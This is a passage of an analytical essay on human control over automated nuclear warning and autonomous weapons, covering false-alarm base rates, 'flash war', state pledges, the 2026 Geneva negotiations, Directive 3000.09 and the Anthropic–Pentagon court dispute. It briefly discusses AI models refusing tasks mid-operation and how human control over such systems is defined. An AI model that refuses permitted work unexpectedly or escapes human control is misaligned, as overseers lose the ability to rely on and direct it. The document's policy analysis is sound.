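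Petrov could not have known this about the clouds, or whether missiles were on their way. He later said that he had thought the odds were about even. If he had been wrong, his report would have used up some of the little time Soviet leaders had to respond. We can't know what his superiors would have done with a warning, and neither could he, so it is not certain that he prevented a war.

An engineer could have turned Petrov's first reason into a rule that the system ignore small attacks. But that rule would not have caught the false alarm of November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live warning system and American screens showed a massive Soviet attack. An enemy that knew the rule would also know how many missiles it could fire without a response. Petrov's doubts about the new satellites would have been harder to program, because they concerned the reliability of the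 system reporting the attack.

One good guess by Petrov doesn't show that people are reliable. Another officer in his place might have passed on the warning, and the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode a machine that was right. Lowther and McGiffin's system might also have caught the error, provided it waited for the radars to confirm the satellites' report. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, wouldn't have acted, because no nuclear weapon had exploded.

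### Why most alarms would be false

Petrov had another reason for doubt that applies to any warning of a very rare event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000, and that the warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack.

Over a million periods, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. In the other 999,900 periods, it would give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of all alarms (99 of roughly 1,099) would be real.

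Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would still be only about 9% likely to be real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise that probability to about 91%.

A second sensor can reduce false alarms this much, but only if it fails for different reasons. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, and the system responds only when both give an alarm. If their errors are independent, a double alarm is about 99% likely to be real. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers the second, the likelihood drops to about 50%.

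Lowther and McGiffin want several algorithms of different designs to agree before data goes any further, with a person stepping in if the algorithms disagree. They compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. But several programs that read the same satellite picture could all mistake the same sunlit cloud for a rocket. Radar is a better check because it detects objects in a different way.

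An alarm is more believable in a crisis. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, an alarm from the original system would be about 91% likely to be real. This partly supports Lowther and McGiffin's idea of switching to automatic only in a crisis. But false alarms may become more common then too, because both sides move forces and put more aircraft in the air. The whole calculation also depends on whether the chance of attack has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. No sensor can measure that, so somebody has to judge it from what they know of the other government.

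### When both sides automate

If two countries both use automated systems, the systems could respond to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene, and neither country can remove that risk alone. Paul Scharre fears such a "flash war", which he names after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes.

Neither system has to malfunction for this to happen. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other's program set its price about 27% above the first's. Both rules made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price by more than a quarter each time both ran, until it passed $23 million.

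Two military systems could do the same. Suppose one country's system disperses its missile launchers whenever its rival raises its alert, and the rival's system raises its alert whenever it detects launchers dispersing. Each government may regard its own rule as defensive. If each response takes ten seconds, the systems would respond 12 times in two minutes, before either leader had finished a first telephone call.

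Most of the market's losses in 2010 were soon reversed, and stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that nobody has that power over two countries at war. Governments could build a pause into their own systems, but each would worry that its rival hadn't. They also can't properly test for the problem, because it depends on how the enemy's system works, which the enemy keeps secret.

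This fear is most relevant to alerts, cyberattacks and conventional strikes, where a system could act many times before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Two dead hands triggered only by nuclear explosions would not act until a war had already begun.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

By late 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea had not said so.

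In the best-known promise, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 16 November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom use broader wording that covers human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" could apply to a system that chooses which options a leader sees, whereas the American and Chinese wording mentions only the decision itself.

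US law gives the president sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This declaration is weaker than a prohibition, and Congress didn't pass a 2023 bill that would have denied funding for autonomous nuclear launches without meaningful human control.

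On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments.

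The resolution first passed in the Assembly's disarmament committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted no. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, which is probably the later vote of the full Assembly. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from Singapore's RSIS, reports that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

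These votes don't necessarily contradict the promises. The resolution covers the whole command system, including early warning and communications, while most of the promises concern only the decision to use a weapon. A government could sincerely intend to keep that decision with a person and still not want the UN to oversee the software that supports it.

Pressure from other countries continued in 2026. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June, many participants said humans must make decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. At a conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, but all nine boycotted the conference (The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons*).

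Other countries can do little to check whether a government keeps its promise. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Inspectors have no comparable way to check a command system, and its owner could switch it to manual for the inspection and back to automatic afterwards.

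The promises also leave "human control" undefined. Russia has promised human control while apparently keeping Perimeter. The two are consistent if an officer in the bunker makes the final decision, but much less so if the launch follows automatically. Lowther and McGiffin say their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority, because the president chooses the responses beforehand. If a choice made in peacetime counts as human control, a government could build a dead hand without breaking its promise.

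## Who has set limits: treaty talks, military rules and AI suppliers

Governments' promises about nuclear weapons aren't legally binding, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Armed forces have their own rules, but they can rewrite them. One of the US defence department's AI suppliers tried to set limits through its contracts, and the two fought in court in 2026.

### The consensus rule in Geneva

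The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon and binds only the countries that join it. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them before armies had used them. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined it, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞.

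The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including one to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to such negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

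Japan made a reasonable case for consensus in a 2024 submission to the UN. It argued that rules work only if the countries with advanced weapons take part, and that those countries won't join a treaty written over their objections. The drawback of consensus is that the governments with the most to lose from a strict rule decide how strict it will be.

*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in March that some countries might negotiate a breakaway treaty elsewhere if the talks failed. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the convention had only restricted them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and some European countries have recently left it because of threats from Russia. The main producers of autonomous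 weapons would probably stay out of a breakaway treaty too. The treaty might still influence what people think of such weapons, which matters if Sparrow is right that custom partly determines whether using them shows contempt.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group was instructed only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The elements could therefore become a binding protocol or a political declaration, or lead to no agreement.

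The group's drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than meaningful human control. In the version it presented in January 2026, the chair's team moved this phrase from the part about existing legal duties to the measures specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). The move probably made the phrase easier to accept for governments that deny that existing law requires human control. It also made it easier for them to treat such control as optional.

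One advantage of the new wording is that the draft spelled out what it meant. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the main components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on scale, type of target, time, area and number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission
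- the ability to deactivate the weapon

A commander could check each of these before launching a drone against the convoy, whereas "meaningful" is too vague to check.

"Meaningful" human control ruled out token involvement, such as pressing a button on cue, but "context-appropriate" control sets no such minimum. A government could argue that it is appropriate to have no control after launch when the enemy is jamming every radio link. In January, some observers asked for a statement that people must always keep judgment and control over a weapon's critical functions. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow such judgment and control. By September, the loss of the word "meaningful" had itself become a topic, and a side event listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

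At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations objected that this would not protect civilians. Good faith requires sincerity but not adequate knowledge, so an officer who approved the strike on the school in Minab from an outdated file may well have acted in good faith.

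Some delegations argued that the text should not refer to human control because the phrase doesn't appear in the law of armed conflict. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet present-day problems, not whether existing law already uses the wording. This is a good answer if the aim is to make new law, but it is less useful against governments that think no new law is necessary, such as the United States and Russia.

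According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the report the group adopted by consensus in September, states should use these weapons under responsible human command and control, suitably limit the targets, duration, area and scale of operations, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

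The report does not count a weapon as autonomous if the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. This definition sensibly excludes a drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot has picked. It also seems to exclude the weapons used when an officer approves forty strikes from a software-generated list, since she formally chooses each target. The warning about automation bias would be at least as useful to her as to anyone the report covers.

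The ICRC had called an earlier draft a robust framework, but it complained in a later working paper that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. The final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, although the ban had wide support. Governments reached consensus in September partly by leaving out the rules that would have constrained them most.

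### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Governments arrived with very different proposals for what the expert group should do next.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
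| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of discussing them all again. By March, more than 70 states had supported negotiations based on the expert group's draft.

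The United States argued for a non-binding text because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown new legal limits were necessary. The point about speed is fair, because a protocol agreed in 2028 might take years to enter into force. But a government could also drop a non-binding text at once, perhaps in the first week of a war.

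Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The dispute came down to the verb "negotiate", which some delegations would not accept, according to Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference settled on "elaborate" instead.

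Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the expert group must produce an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of the law of armed conflict apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether that law needs developing, and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. It will meet in March and at the end of August 2027, and report in 2028.

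This goes further than the previous mandate, because the group must now write an instrument rather than a list of elements for one. But the group will also decide on its recommendation by consensus, so a government that refused to negotiate a protocol in 2026 can block a recommendation for one in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are accurate, since the work will continue but no government has to accept its result.

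The rest of the conference went badly. Its members could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, and never formally reviewed how the convention was working. That is a poor sign for a process that needs the same governments to agree on something much harder within two years. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

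### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Until governments agree on a treaty, the most detailed limits are those armed forces set for themselves. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which the US defence department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule doesn't ban weapons that attack without a person's approval, though people sometimes think it does. The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

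Suppose an American company proposes a drone that would hunt for trucks on its own, like the one in the convoy example. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project before formal development starts. A similar group must approve the drone again before troops receive it. In between, engineers must test it in realistic conditions, including ones where an enemy tries to fool it, and lawyers must review it. The drone must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator.

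These are substantial requirements, and the one about time and area resembles the limits the ICRC wants. But the directive lets the commander decide what those limits are. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, which is when a hasty decision is most likely. The directive also exempts some weapons from these reviews, such as supervised guns that defend crewed ships against missiles. Because its rules concern weapons, they do little about software that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

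The department wrote the directive and can change it. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, but has asked for information about them. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents. The bill would also help Congress learn of problems, but like the two acts, it would not prohibit any weapon.

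In 2026 the US Defense Department moved towards fewer restrictions. In his AI strategy of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Because US law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, the clause would let the department use a supplier's model in such weapons.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that the two sides mostly don't dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, the mass surveillance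 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the autumn of 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March.

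Claude was reportedly used in the American capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, and the dispute worsened when the two sides later disagreed about whether the contract had allowed its use in an operation abroad. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the government exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was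 essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made a formal determination under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. He also designated Anthropic under a second law, Section 3252. Meanwhile, the US military kept using Claude in the war on Iran.

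### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, in separate courts because the dispute involved two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans, and issued a preliminary injunction that month. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April it declined to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

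Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it based its case on distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which the First Amendment's protection of free speech forbids. She noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation and wrote that "we are very close here". She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

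On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
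| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the laws explains part of this. The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that a supplier's motive is irrelevant under the law (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026)). He wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)).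 Henderson replied in her dissent that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The courts disagreed about free speech and described the technology very differently, and the wording of the laws explains neither difference. According to Lin, the limits on the department's use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the department was doing with the model. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his fear of "overly constrained AI models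 shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

This difference matters because a trained refusal can make a weapon fail in the middle of a battle, while a contract term can't. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and its ability, in theory, to send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused. In one known example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

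An army can reasonably worry about unexpected refusals, but any language model may refuse a task unexpectedly, including one whose maker has accepted every lawful use. A designation removes one company's models and leaves the same risk in the others. The sensible remedy is to test a model for refusals before relying on it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one covering every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because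 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court rehears the case, the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Who should decide whether a model is reliable enough

The courts had to interpret statutes and the Constitution, but they didn't have to decide whether a supplier should restrict how an army uses its product.

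Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told the department that the limits came from knowledge of how these models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess its operational expertise. A developer usually knows more than its customers about where a model fails. If nobody in the chain of command has that knowledge, nobody there meets the tracing condition for meaningful human control, even if they are willing to accept responsibility.

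The government's argument is about authority. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the institute's brief supporting the government, which argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Amodei was not elected, and a different company might refuse to let an army use its model to defend a particular ally. Few people who admire Anthropic's limits would want that company to make the final decision.

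This argument is strongest against a supplier that approves or vetoes missions one at a time. Amodei denied wanting that power, and said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). A fixed limit that both sides know before delivery is more like a tyre maker's refusal to certify its tyres above a certain speed, which leaves the army free to buy other tyres. The department has a good claim, based on democratic authority, to choose its suppliers, but it is much harder to see why that authority should entitle it to punish one for declining a sale.

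But choosing another supplier works only while there are others to choose from. If the few companies with the most capable models all adopted the same limit, they would be setting a national policy that no legislature had voted on. Anthropic based its case partly on reliability. A company that objects because its model makes too many mistakes should withdraw the objection once the model improves, and tests could show when that happens. But Anthropic also argued that giving up its limits would betray the purpose for which it was founded, and better test results wouldn't resolve that objection.

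The limit on autonomous weapons was narrow as well. If press reports that Claude ranked targets in Iran are correct, that use was probably within Anthropic's terms, because an officer approved each strike. The contract barred the use of Claude in weapons that attack by themselves, but it did not ensure that officers had time to question Claude's recommendations.

Five academics whom Varella cites, including Schwarz and Renic, argue that companies can't be the last defence against unreasonable government demands. People on both sides of the dispute could accept this. A supplier's limit restricts a customer only until the customer finds a more accommodating supplier, and in this case the customer found one within a few hours.

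### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department soon after the government turned against Anthropic. Under its reported wording, the AI system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. His January order would give all of them much the same terms.

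| Terms | Use in lethal autonomous weapons | Who can loosen the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two exceptions | Prohibited | Anthropic, by agreeing to new terms |
| OpenAI's reported clause | Prohibited where existing rules require human control | Congress or the department, by changing those rules |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if lawful | No specific limit beyond the law |

OpenAI's clause is a compromise in one respect, because it puts the existing rules into the contract, so a use that broke them would also breach the contract. But it adds no limit of its own, and it depends on a requirement for "human control" that may not exist. Directive 3000.09 instead requires appropriate levels of human judgment. Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, American diplomats in Geneva were refusing to accept the term "human control".

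OpenAI could reply that nobody can exercise appropriate judgment over a weapon without some control over it, so the directive triggers the clause. That reading is plausible, but the department would probably dispute it. Even if OpenAI is right, the department could remove the requirement by revising its directive, without asking OpenAI or Congress.
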